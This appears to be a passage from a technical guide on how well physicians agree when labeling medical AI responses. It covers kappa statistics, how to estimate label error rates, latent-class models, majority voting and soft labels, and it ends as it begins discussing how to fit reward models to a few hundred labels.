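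The verbal grade given to agreement also depends on the statistic, so an author can currently get a better grade by changing the statistic. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same ratings from one pair of clinicians assessing patients for schizoid personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565, which is moderate, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be substantial. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* considers the Landis and Koch grades inappropriate for AC1, and *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* notes that AC1 is generally higher than kappa and has no agreed thresholds of its own.

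Even when the grade fits the statistic, it does not show whether the labels are good enough for a given purpose. In the running example, agreement is "substantial", yet the physicians disagree on 30 of the 75 responses that at least one of them rejected. That may be acceptable for fitting a reward model but is rather a lot for testing one. Agreement also does not directly measure how many labels are wrong, since two physicians can make the same mistake.

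### How precise a kappa is

A kappa from a few hundred responses is an estimate, and a different sample would give a different value. If chance agreement is treated as fixed, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − chance agreement)

where p is the observed agreement and n the number of responses that both physicians marked. For the running example this is 1.96 × √(0.09/300) / 0.32, or about 0.11 either way, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.80. If the physicians had double-marked only 50 responses with the same pattern, the margin would be 0.26 and the range 0.43 to 0.95, which covers moderate, substantial and almost perfect.

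The margin also widens as wrong answers become rarer. With 300 responses and 90% raw agreement, the margin is about 0.11 when each physician accepts 80% of the responses and 0.19 when each accepts 90%.

The formula assumes that responses are independent, but those in the running example are not, because the 300 responses include three for each of 100 questions. If a badly worded question leads the physicians to disagree on one response, they may also disagree on the other two. In the extreme case, where they disagree on all three responses to a question or on none, the estimate is only as precise as one from 100 independent responses, and the margin grows to 0.18. A team can account for this by resampling whole questions when it calculates the interval.

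Kappa can be unreliable even when two raters almost always agree. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two vascular surgeons with more than ten years of experience independently rated 110 chatbot responses, five to each of 22 patient questions about vascular surgery. On the scale for potential clinical risk, they gave the same rating to 98.2% of the responses, but kappa was only 0.49, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.

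The paper used weighted kappa, which treats a small difference on a scale as partial agreement, but the weighting has no effect here because neither surgeon seems to have used the highest risk rating. The published figures fit a table in which both surgeons flagged one response, each flagged one more that the other did not, and neither flagged the remaining 107. With only three flagged responses, changing one of the 220 ratings could change kappa greatly. If one surgeon had withdrawn the flag they shared, kappa would have dropped to about −0.01, which is worse than chance. If one surgeon had instead added a flag to match the other's, it would have risen to 0.80, the top of the substantial range.

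The same two surgeons had a weighted kappa of 0.90 on a different scale, which covered whether a response gave its authors, sources and dates. Their exact agreement was lower on this scale, at 89.1%, but the scores varied more. The 110 responses contained too little clinical risk to test how well the surgeons judged it, so the difference in kappa is not evidence that they judged authorship well and clinical risk badly.

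This pattern of high agreement and low kappa is common when nearly everything passes. Two experts who checked rubric criteria for Zhu and colleagues agreed on the medical validity of 99.3% of 272 criteria, but their kappa was 0.496. These figures, too, would result if both experts rejected one criterion and each rejected one more that the other accepted.

### Where physicians disagree on HealthBench

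*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines in detail why physicians disagree about model responses. For part of the HealthBench benchmark, physicians judged whether a response met a given criterion, such as recommending emergency care when the symptoms call for it. The paper analyses 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and 94% of the cases were judged by exactly two physicians.

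The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Overall they marked 77.0% as met, so chance agreement is about 0.65 and kappa is roughly 0.36. That is about half the kappa in the running example, at a similar prevalence.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the labels by source. Differences in how strict physicians are account for only 2.4%, and differences in how hard the criteria are to meet account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% comes from the individual case. Strict or lenient physicians are thus a minor problem. When they left out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points.

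The remaining 81.8% of the variation includes real differences between good and bad responses, which physicians may agree on completely, because Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no term for the case itself. They attribute the 81.8% only to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and being inconsistent from one occasion to the next. A kappa of 0.36 implies that about 36% of the variation is common to two physicians who mark the same case. Criteria account for 15.8 points of that, which leaves about 21 points of real differences between cases inside the 81.8%. Disagreement over individual cases is still the largest part, at roughly 60% of all variation.

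Most of the obvious explanations did not account for the disagreement. No two of 26 medical specialties differed reliably in their disagreement rates. Physicians did not agree more in their own specialty either, but the analysis inferred each physician's specialty from the cases they received, so it could have missed a real effect. A model given the full text of the question, response and criterion could not predict which cases physicians would disagree on.

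Missing information was the clearest exception. A separate group of physicians had agreed on tags for some of the questions, showing whether the question lacked context or was ambiguous, or whether the medicine itself was uncertain. These tags cover 8,526 cases:

| Type of question | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
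| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed twice as often when the question left something out. For example, if a question asks for the dose of a child's antibiotic without giving the child's weight, one physician may accept a typical dose while another expects the response to ask for the weight first. Physicians disagreed no more than usual when medical knowledge was itself unsettled, perhaps because physicians who know the evidence is weak can agree that a response should say so.

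A team can use this finding by adding missing facts to a question before anyone marks the responses. Most of the disagreement would remain, however, because the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, and physicians still disagreed on 13% of cases with complete questions.

Disagreement was also concentrated on borderline responses. The disagreement rate was 1.9% where nearly all of a response's marks were "met" and reached 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since physicians who give almost only one label have little room to disagree. Some of the difference remained when Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the case being examined from their estimate of the response's quality.

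No HealthBench physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, though it could be a lot. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. If physicians are that inconsistent about medical answers, asking the same physician twice would expose many of the same disputes as asking a second physician.

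### Whole answers and single sentences

The unit that a physician marks can matter as much as who marks it. In CQA-EVAL, Bologna and colleagues tested this with six physicians, divided into two groups of three. Each group received 50 patient questions with three answers per question, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and all three members annotated every answer. Each physician rated half of their assigned answers as a whole and the other half sentence by sentence, with up to six sampled sentences per answer.

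Physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated sentences than when they rated whole answers. On a three-level scale, Randolph's kappa was 0.90 for sentences (about 93% raw agreement) and 0.74 for whole answers (about 83%). When answers were labeled incorrect if they contained any incorrect sentence, agreement on the resulting binary labels was still 0.88.

Agreement on relevance showed the opposite pattern, at 0.71 for whole answers and about 0.3 for sentences. A physician can check a single claim about a drug against medical knowledge, but often can't tell whether a sentence is relevant without the sentences around it. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was low in both designs. Bologna and colleagues suggest this is because the physician has to think of what an answer should have contained, which is harder than checking what it does contain.

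The agreement figures for correctness need some caution because the physicians found few errors. When they rated individual sentences, the average correctness rating was above 0.9 out of 1 for all three kinds of answer. Randolph's kappa does not adjust for this skew. If 95% of the labels were "correct", a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.37. CQA-EVAL therefore shows that physicians seldom disagree about whether a single sentence is correct, but it is weak evidence that they would find the same errors.

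Rating each sentence separately may also reduce a bias toward long, detailed answers. Annotators gave physician-written answers 0.78 for correctness when rating whole answers and 0.99 when rating sentence by sentence. These answers were shorter than the models' answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that annotators who rate whole answers mistake length and detail for correctness. A reward model trained on whole-answer labels could learn to prefer long answers.

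Sentence-level marking takes nearly twice as long as rating the whole answer, so each physician would need about 38 hours instead of 20 for the running example's 300 responses. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings based on three sentences per answer took about as long as rating the whole answer and correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six. Sampling three sentences works for comparing the average quality of models, but it is riskier for correctness labels, because if exactly one of six sentences is wrong, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

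Physicians in the study also repeated some of their ratings at the end. On correctness, they agreed with themselves 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences, whereas different physicians agreed with each other more on sentences than on whole answers. The comparison of repeated ratings used only six answers per physician, too few to establish whether sentence-level marks are less stable.

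### Short answers, reasoning steps, criteria and preferences

The German short-answer benchmark is the closest published match to the running example, because its physicians also marked each answer correct or incorrect. Philipp and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.61 between pairs of physicians, with raw agreement from 80% to 89% depending on which model wrote the answers. Prevalence visibly affected Cohen's kappa. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers by Gemma 3 4B, a weak model that was usually wrong, and on 82.9% of those by the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was slightly lower for the weak model, at 0.62 against 0.66. Randolph's kappa was higher for the weak model, at 0.78 against 0.66.

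*MedPRMBench* measured agreement on single reasoning steps. Two physicians independently reviewed each of 1,000 reasoning chains into which the developers had inserted errors. They agreed on whether a step was erroneous for 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69 (interval 0.67 to 0.71). The running example has the same kappa but 90% agreement, because its labels are lopsided, whereas about half of these steps counted as erroneous.

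This agreement probably overstates how often physicians would agree unaided. Both physicians saw the same labels proposed by an automated system, and the analysis counted any label a physician accepted as that physician's own. Two physicians who each accepted a wrong label without much thought would therefore count as agreeing. The same effect is likely whenever annotators see a model's label for a response before they label it themselves.

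In a larger comparison, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had two separate groups of Chinese physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, decide whether responses by 11 models met the criteria for 250 clinical cases. With 30 criteria per case, this gave 82,500 pairs of decisions. The paper reports macro-F1, the average of the agreement on "met" and the agreement on "not met". For the running example, it would be the average of 94% and 75%, or 0.84. The macro-F1 in *ClinConsensus* averaged 0.77 across the models. Because each group marked slightly more than half of the criteria as met, this corresponds to a raw agreement of about 77% and a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.54.

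Agreement among the physicians depended heavily on which model wrote the response. Macro-F1 was 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.71 for Kimi K2.5. In one case, about a patient with diabetes and chest tightness, it was 0.92 for Grok 4.1 Fast's response and 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6's. Claude's response was medically plausible but left some of the required advice implicit, such as exactly when to seek emergency care. The physicians disagreed on whether general advice was enough to meet a specific criterion. Agreement measured on a policy's responses may therefore not hold after training changes how the policy writes.

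The lowest figures come from comparisons between two answers. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) asked doctors specializing in radiology and pathology whether one answer was more correct or the two were equally good or equally bad. Two doctors marked each of four batches of 100 questions. They agreed on 36% to 49% of the questions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.27 in the first batch and between 0.07 and 0.12 in the other three.

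Across all criteria, most disagreements were over whether one answer was better or the two were about equal. The doctors seldom preferred opposite answers. The low kappas are therefore weak evidence that doctors disagree about medical facts, but they suggest that judgments of small differences in quality between long answers make poor training labels. The study contains another case of the kappa paradox. In three batches, the doctors agreed on 95% of the questions about demographic bias, and the agreement expected by chance was also 95%.

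### Comparing the figures

| Source | What the annotators judged | Raw agreement | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Short answer, correct or incorrect | 80–89% | Cohen's kappa, average 0.61 |
| *MedPRMBench* | Reasoning step, erroneous or not, with a proposed label in view | 85% | Cohen's kappa 0.69 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | One criterion for a response, met or not met | about 78% | Cohen's kappa about 0.36* |
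| Zheng and colleagues | One criterion for a response, met or not met | about 77%* | Macro-F1, average 0.77 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Correctness of a whole answer, three levels | about 83%* | Randolph's kappa 0.74 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Correctness of a sentence, three levels | about 93%* | Randolph's kappa 0.90 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Which of two answers is more correct, four options | 36–49% | Cohen's kappa 0.07–0.27* |
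| Zhong and colleagues | Clinical risk of a response, three levels | 98% | Weighted kappa 0.49 |

\* Calculated from the published figures.

Ranking these studies by the last column would be a mistake because the 0.90 for sentences and the 0.69 for reasoning steps come from different formulas. The formula used for sentences gives high values whenever nearly everything is correct. Even the same ratings can produce very different coefficients. In *MedTutor* (2026), three radiologists rated whether a system had chosen suitable keywords for a case, and their ratings gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.335 but an average pairwise kappa of 0.627.

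Agreement is hard to compare across studies even when they use the same statistic. The two physicians who rated Bangla answers for Ahmed and colleagues gave identical ratings to 62.5% of them, and their weighted kappa was 0.76. In *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026), two oncology nurses rated the correctness of 165 responses and gave identical ratings to 62.4%, but their weighted kappa was only 0.47, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.61. Large differences were about equally rare in both studies, at 6% and 7% of responses respectively. The difference in kappa probably comes from the scales, which had five and four levels respectively, and from how widely the ratings were spread, because the same disagreements lower kappa more when most ratings are close together.

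Studies also differ in which annotators and items they count. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* reports a kappa of 0.921 among five of its six medical experts, using a version of kappa that allows more than two annotators. The calculation excludes the sixth expert as an outlier and covers only a small set of control questions, 15 in each expert's batch. Removing the annotator who disagrees most nearly always raises agreement, whether or not that annotator was wrong.

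The German benchmark is probably the best guide for a team planning a set like the one in the running example, and it suggests that 90% agreement is slightly optimistic. At 80% prevalence, a kappa of 0.61 would mean about 37 disputed responses instead of 30. If the responses were long advice and the physicians agreed only as well as those in HealthBench, a kappa of 0.36 would mean about 61 disputed responses. Kappa from one set is only a rough guide to kappa in another, but the difference is large enough to affect how many responses a third physician would have to settle.

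## What agreement implies about errors in the labels

Raw agreement and kappa measure how closely two physicians' marks match. A team that trains on those marks needs to know the label error rate e, the probability that a recorded label differs from the one a fully informed judgment would give. The team can't count these errors directly without the fully informed judgments, but it can estimate e from agreement if it makes assumptions about how the errors arise.

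### The simplest estimate

Suppose each of two physicians mislabels a share e of the responses, and one physician's errors have nothing to do with the other's. With only two labels to choose from, they agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², and when both are wrong, which has probability e². Agreement a is therefore

a = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

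In the running example a is 0.90, so e is about 5.3%, or 16 wrong labels per physician. The two would be wrong together on only about one response, so nearly all the errors are among the 30 disputed responses, where exactly one physician must be wrong. Agreement of 77.5%, as on HealthBench, gives an error rate of about 12.9%. As agreement rises from 80% to 89%, the range in the German short-answer benchmark, the error rate falls from 11.3% to 5.8%.

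The formula depends on five assumptions:

1. Every response has one right label.
2. Both physicians have the same error rate.
3. They mislabel correct and incorrect responses equally often.
4. Their errors are independent, which also means that no responses are much harder than others.
5. Both are right more often than wrong.

Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotators Disagree*, extend the calculation to more than two labels under nearly the same assumptions. Their method also requires knowing how common each label really is.

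The second and fifth assumptions do little harm. As *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) notes, two annotators with independent errors disagree only when exactly one of them errs, which has probability e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁). If two physicians disagree 10% of the time, their average error rate is between 5.0%, when one of them makes all the errors, and 5.3%, when both err equally often. The fifth assumption only rules out a second solution, 94.7%, in which physicians nearly always choose the wrong label.

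Sampling error matters more. With 300 independent responses, measured agreement of 90% is compatible with true agreement of about 87% to 93%, and so with an error rate of 3.4% to 7.2%.

### When both physicians make the same mistake

Suppose both physicians learned a guideline that has since changed, and therefore mislabel the same 15 responses (5% of the set). They agree on all 15, so the running example's table, raw agreement and kappa stay the same. On the other 285 responses, the 30 disagreements imply an independent error rate of 5.6%. Each physician then has about 31 wrong labels, for a true error rate of 10.3%, almost twice the estimate.

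Agreement sets a minimum on the labels' average error rate, but no maximum. Each disputed response has one wrong label, so 30 disputes among 600 marks mean an average error rate of at least 5%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a similar result for any number of annotators and labels. If annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy can't exceed roughly the square root of their average agreement. That limit is 94.9% here.

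Shared errors are likely in medicine. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, expected clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients in similar ways, which makes the estimated error rates too low. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), independence essentially requires errors to come from pure mistakes or inattention rather than biases related to the content. Clicking the wrong box is an independent error, but a physician who wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy will repeat the error, and colleagues who trained at the same time may well make it too.

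A wrong reference answer affects every physician who grades responses against it. For the calculation problems in MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 extracted the clinical findings and scripts computed the reference answers from them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* took 50 problems on which these answers conflicted sharply with recomputed ones and had physicians work out the scores without seeing either answer. The physicians' scores matched the original answers on 20% of the problems and the recomputed answers on 74%. The 20% is not typical of the benchmark, because the problems were chosen for their conflicts. But on most of these problems, physicians who only compared responses with the original answers would have agreed with each other on the wrong label.

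Physicians can also make the same error just because a response is hard to judge. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) divides items into easy ones, on which annotators always agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator flips a coin. Two coin flips match half the time, so the 30 disputes in the running example would imply about 60 hard responses, including 30 on which the physicians agreed by chance. If the coin flips are unrelated to the right answer, both physicians are wrong on about 15 of those 30. Each physician's error rate is then 10%, about the same as with the outdated guideline.

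Real physicians probably do better than chance on hard responses, so 10% is pessimistic. But chance agreement can still be common. For an example with 1,000 items, 90% agreement and evenly split labels, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that up to 125 of the 900 agreed items could be agreements by chance, at 95% confidence.

A team can look for shared errors by having a physician with a different background check some of the agreed responses without seeing the marks or the reference answers. A random sample of 50 would contain about three shared errors if both physicians are wrong on 15 of the 270, but probably none if they err independently.

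### When errors fall unevenly

The formula also assumes that physicians mislabel correct and incorrect responses equally often. On that assumption, about 251 of the 300 responses are really correct, and with an error rate of 5.3%, each physician wrongly rejects 13 of them. Those 13 are 22% of the physician's 60 rejections. These mistakes are a serious problem for a reward model, which already has few incorrect responses to learn from.

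The physicians could also be lenient and err only by accepting wrong answers, or strict and err only by rejecting right ones. The table assumes that their errors are independent in all three cases.

| Physicians | Responses really incorrect | Correct responses each one rejects | Incorrect responses each one accepts | Label error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 0 of 220 | 20 of 80 | 6.7% |
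| Even | 49 | 13 of 251 | 3 of 49 | 5.3% |
| Strict | 44 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 44 | 5.3% |

All three rows give the same counts as the running example. The overall error rate hardly changes, but the lenient physicians marked a quarter of the wrong answers correct, while the strict ones marked none of them correct. The set could contain 44 or 80 wrong answers.

Having two physicians mark more responses would not determine their error rates, which Walter and Irwig explain by counting unknowns. Each physician has two error rates, one for correct responses and one for incorrect ones, and the true share of correct responses is a fifth unknown. The four cells of the table supply only three independent numbers, because they must add up to the total. With three physicians there are seven unknowns, and the eight possible combinations of marks supply seven independent numbers. The team therefore needs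 at least three physicians unless it assumes some of the rates.

### Estimating error rates from three or more physicians

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records in which the true answer is unavailable. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Statisticians call this a latent-class model, because the true label is a class that nobody observes. If tⱼ is physician j's mark (1 or 0), the probability of a set of marks is

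P(t₁, …, tₙ) = π ∏ (1 − βⱼ)^tⱼ βⱼ^(1 − tⱼ) + (1 − π) ∏ αⱼ^tⱼ (1 − αⱼ)^(1 − tⱼ)

where π is the share of responses that are really correct, βⱼ is the share of correct responses that physician j rejects, and αⱼ is the share of incorrect responses that physician j accepts.

The fitting procedure starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each physician disagrees with them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each response is correct, which gives more weight to reliable physicians. It re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

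Suppose 80% of responses are correct, and each of three physicians rejects 5% of the correct ones and accepts 20% of the incorrect ones. If two accept a response and one rejects it, the formula's terms for a correct and an incorrect response are proportional to 0.8 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.0361 and 0.2 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.0064, so the response is correct with probability 0.0361/0.0425, or 0.85. If two reject it and one accepts it, the probability is 0.07.

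Walter and Irwig applied the model to three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. The radiologists were looking for pleural thickening, which is scarring of the lining of the lungs. Two of them agreed on 96% of the men, which gives an error rate of 2% under the simple formula. According to the latent-class model, each of these two wrongly reported thickening in about 1% of the men without it, but missed it in about a quarter of the men who had it. Only about 5% of the men had the condition, so the misses had little effect on agreement.

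Those miss rates had standard errors of 11 to 12 points because they were based on only about 90 affected men. The running example probably has fewer incorrect responses than that, so adding a third physician would give only a rough estimate of how often each physician accepts a wrong answer.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states that the method can work when at least three annotators label enough items in common and their labels depend on the true class. The model also assumes that errors are independent once the true label is fixed, so if three physicians make the same errors because they follow the same outdated guideline, it will rate them as accurate.

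Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence overestimated how often those two tests detected the disease, by 9 points in the median case and by about 40 in the worst few percent. Standard checks of fit identified the right pair in 10% to 12% of data sets and wrongly flagged the pair of independent tests in 50% to 65%. With three annotators, a team can't run such a check, because estimating the model uses all seven independent frequencies in the labels and leaves none to test the fit.

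The method used to combine annotators' labels can also change how many errors a team finds. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), three medical students judged 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about hospital stays. By majority vote, 40 answers contained incorrect or contradictory medical knowledge. The count was 224 with MACE, a model that also estimates each annotator's reliability. Without a trusted set of labels, a team cannot tell which count is more accurate.

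### What a majority vote removes

A majority vote needs no model. If three physicians err independently at rate e, the vote is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong, with probability 3e²(1 − e), or when all three are, with probability e³. The total is

3e² − 2e³

If each physician has an error rate of 5.3%, a majority vote of three is wrong 0.8% of the time, or on two or three responses out of 300, compared with 16 for a single physician. At an error rate of 12.9%, the vote is wrong 4.6% of the time. The third physician only has to mark the responses on which the first two disagree, because two matching marks already decide the vote.

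The benefit of a three-way vote depends on where the errors come from. The next table shows its result under each of the three explanations for the running example's 90% agreement.

| Source of errors | One physician's error rate | Error rate of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone mislabels the same 5%; other errors are independent | 10.3% | 5.9% |
| Coin flips on 60 hard responses | 10.0% | 10.0% |

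Voting doesn't help with the coin flips because the majority of three coin flips is also a coin flip. The third physician's marks also wouldn't show which row applies if every pair of physicians agreed on 90% of the responses. When three people choose between two labels and are not unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. If a is the average agreement between pairs, the share of unanimous responses is therefore (3a − 1)/2, or 85% here, whatever the source of the errors. Soni and Demner-Fushman's figures fit this formula. Pairs of students agreed 83.8% of the time on whether an AI response at least partly answered the question, and all three agreed 75.7% of the time.

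Agreement is more informative in larger groups, because five annotators guessing at random between two labels would all match only once in 16 times on average. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that if five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of those 660 were labeled by guessing, even though kappa for the whole set would be only about 0.64. But unanimity among five physicians does not rule out an error that all five share.

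### Is agreement a ceiling?

Papers often treat agreement between annotators as the best score a model can reach. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for the origin of this claim with help from a professional literature search service and found no paper that established it. They found six papers describing 20 systems that scored above the annotators' agreement.

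In the running example, if the physicians' errors are independent, a perfect model matches one physician's labels 94.7% of the time. The other physician matches them only 90% of the time, because both physicians make errors. A model's score against one physician's labels therefore has a ceiling of 1 − e, which is higher than a. If the errors are random, no model can reliably beat this ceiling, because it would have to predict them.

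This ceiling applies to the measured score, not the model's true accuracy. Random errors partly cancel out during training, because the model learns the label given to most of the similar responses. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. The model agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.16. In some further simulations, the model lost this advantage because it lacked information that the annotators used.

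Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small classifier on 2,818 messages after replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. They left the test labels unchanged. When they changed 40% of the training labels at random, the classifier got about 78% of the test items right, compared with 87% when they changed none.

The kind of error mattered as well as the amount. Random errors in 20% of the labels led to a loss of 3.4 points. The loss was 7.4 points when Khan and Misri always replaced a label with the option most easily confused with it. Language models wrote all the labels and each noisy setting had a single training run, so the sizes of these losses are uncertain. The difference is still what one would expect if models average out random errors and learn consistent ones. With only a few hundred labels, a model also has far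 fewer examples over which to average out errors than it does with 2,818.

Shared errors can make a worse model score higher. With the outdated guideline, a perfect model contradicts both physicians on the 15 affected responses and scores 89.7% against one physician's labels, while a model that is perfect except for having learned the outdated rule scores 94.7%. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports a similar effect with errors taken from real annotators. For the more difficult kinds of error, performance on the noisy test labels appeared to rise as errors were added, while performance on clean labels fell.

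Xu and colleagues show that, with two possible labels, a measured score is still a safe lower limit on true accuracy as long as the model is right on more than half of the items that the annotators got wrong. A model that has learned the annotators' shared errors may not meet this condition, and checking it requires better labels.

### Disagreement without a right answer

So far, we have assumed that each response has one correct label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who studied annotation by large groups of people, called the single truth a myth and argued that disagreement among annotators carries information about the item. Suppose six of ten physicians would accept a response that recommends early surgery, and the other four would prefer to wait. On this view, the accurate label is 0.6, and rounding it to 1 hides a real division in medical opinion.

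A reward model can learn from such a soft label. If p is the label and r is the model's score, training minimizes

−p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r)

which is lowest when r equals p. The model then learns to predict the share of physicians who would accept a response. Bucarelli and colleagues cite work by Peterson and others in which soft labels built from many people's judgments made models more accurate on unfamiliar data and harder to fool. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) takes the more traditional view that each label is a noisy measurement of a true one. It separates errors due to ambiguous items from those due to annotators' habits or to one person's inconsistency.

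The main objection to soft labels is that a reward for factual correctness requires a decision about whether the response is correct. A response that recommends daily methotrexate is dangerous even if four physicians in ten overlook the dose, yet a soft label of 0.4 would reward it more than a harmless wrong answer that every physician rejects. The 0.85 in the latent-class example is instead the probability that the response is right, given how reliable each physician is. In principle, a correctness reward needs that probability rather than the share of physicians who approve.

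The objection is convincing for facts such as a drug's dose or a confirmed diagnosis. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman write about language, but they themselves mention medical conditions as a case where a true label presumably exists even when the diagnosis is very hard. The objection is weaker for treatment decisions that depend on how a patient weighs risks. However, unsettled medicine may explain less of the disagreement than expected, since the HealthBench physicians did not disagree more often where the medicine was unsettled.

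With two physicians, a soft label can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and 0.5 doesn't show whether one of them made a mistake or the profession is divided. The team in the running example can find out by having the two discuss the 30 disputed responses. If one physician admits a mistake, the team should correct the label. If both stand by their marks and give good reasons, 0.5 is a reasonable label for fitting the reward model, but the response should be left out of the test set because either verdict would be defensible.

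## Fitting a reward model to a few hundred labels

Once the team has settled its labels, it has 300 responses, each paired with a question and labeled 1 or 0. It now needs a model whose scores match those labels and are also accurate for responses that no physician has read.

### The scoring layer and the loss

A reward model usually starts as a language model trained to predict the next word on a large body of text. The model turns the text it is given into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer turns the embedding into a probability for every possible next word. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the embedding has about 4,000 numbers. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual conversion, in which developers replace the last layer with a scoring layer that outputs a single probability that the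 text is correct.

For the running example, the model reads a question x followed by a response y, and the scoring layer computes

r(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the embedding at the end of the response, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

Some developers keep the original last layer and read the score from it. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to check medical reasoning one step at a time. After each step the model predicts a plus or a minus sign, and the probability of the plus sign is the score. *MedPRMBench* scores models the same way and counts a step as correct if that probability is at least 0.5.

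Fitting means adjusting the weights to reduce the same loss as for soft labels, called cross-entropy, averaged over all responses:

L = −(1/n) Σ [tᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

where tᵢ is the physician's mark on response i, rᵢ is the model's score and n is the number of responses. A response marked correct adds 0.11 to the sum if its score is 0.9, and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. A model that gives every response in the running example a score of 0.8, the share marked correct, has a loss of 0.50. The fitted model has to get below 0.50 on responses left out of the fitting before the team can conclude that it has learned anything about individual responses.

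The loss rises steeply when a confident score contradicts a label. If the model scores a correct response 0.99 but the physician marked it 0 by mistake, that response adds 4.6 to the total loss, over 400 times as much as it would with the right label. Once the model fits the easy responses, further training therefore mostly teaches it to reproduce the physician's mistakes. Developers limit this by making only a few passes over the data and stopping when the loss on held-out responses no longer falls.

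### How much of the model to train

The option that takes the least compute is to train only the scoring layer and keep the rest of the model frozen. For example, in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) computed embeddings with existing models and fitted small neural networks or decision trees to them. This took so little compute that they could do more than 12,000 experimental runs.

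At the other extreme, Yun and colleagues trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, using a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and a very low learning rate. Duan and colleagues describe a model whose developers trained the scoring layer first and the whole model afterwards. A new scoring layer starts with random weights, so if the whole model were trained from the start, the layer's early errors could damage what the model learned in pretraining.

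An intermediate option is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536.

Even the smallest option, a scoring layer, has about 4,000 weights, while the team has only 300 labeled responses. The layer can nearly always reproduce any set of marks exactly, even random ones, so a perfect fit to the training labels is no evidence that the model works. A penalty on large weights helps because it discourages fits that rely on many small coincidences.

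None of these papers compares the three options on a few hundred medical labels. It is sensible to fit the scoring layer with a penalty first, then try added weights, and keep the larger fit only if it lowers the loss on held-out questions. The scoring layer takes minutes to fit, so the team can refit it with different questions held out to see how much the result depends on the split.

### What pretraining supplies

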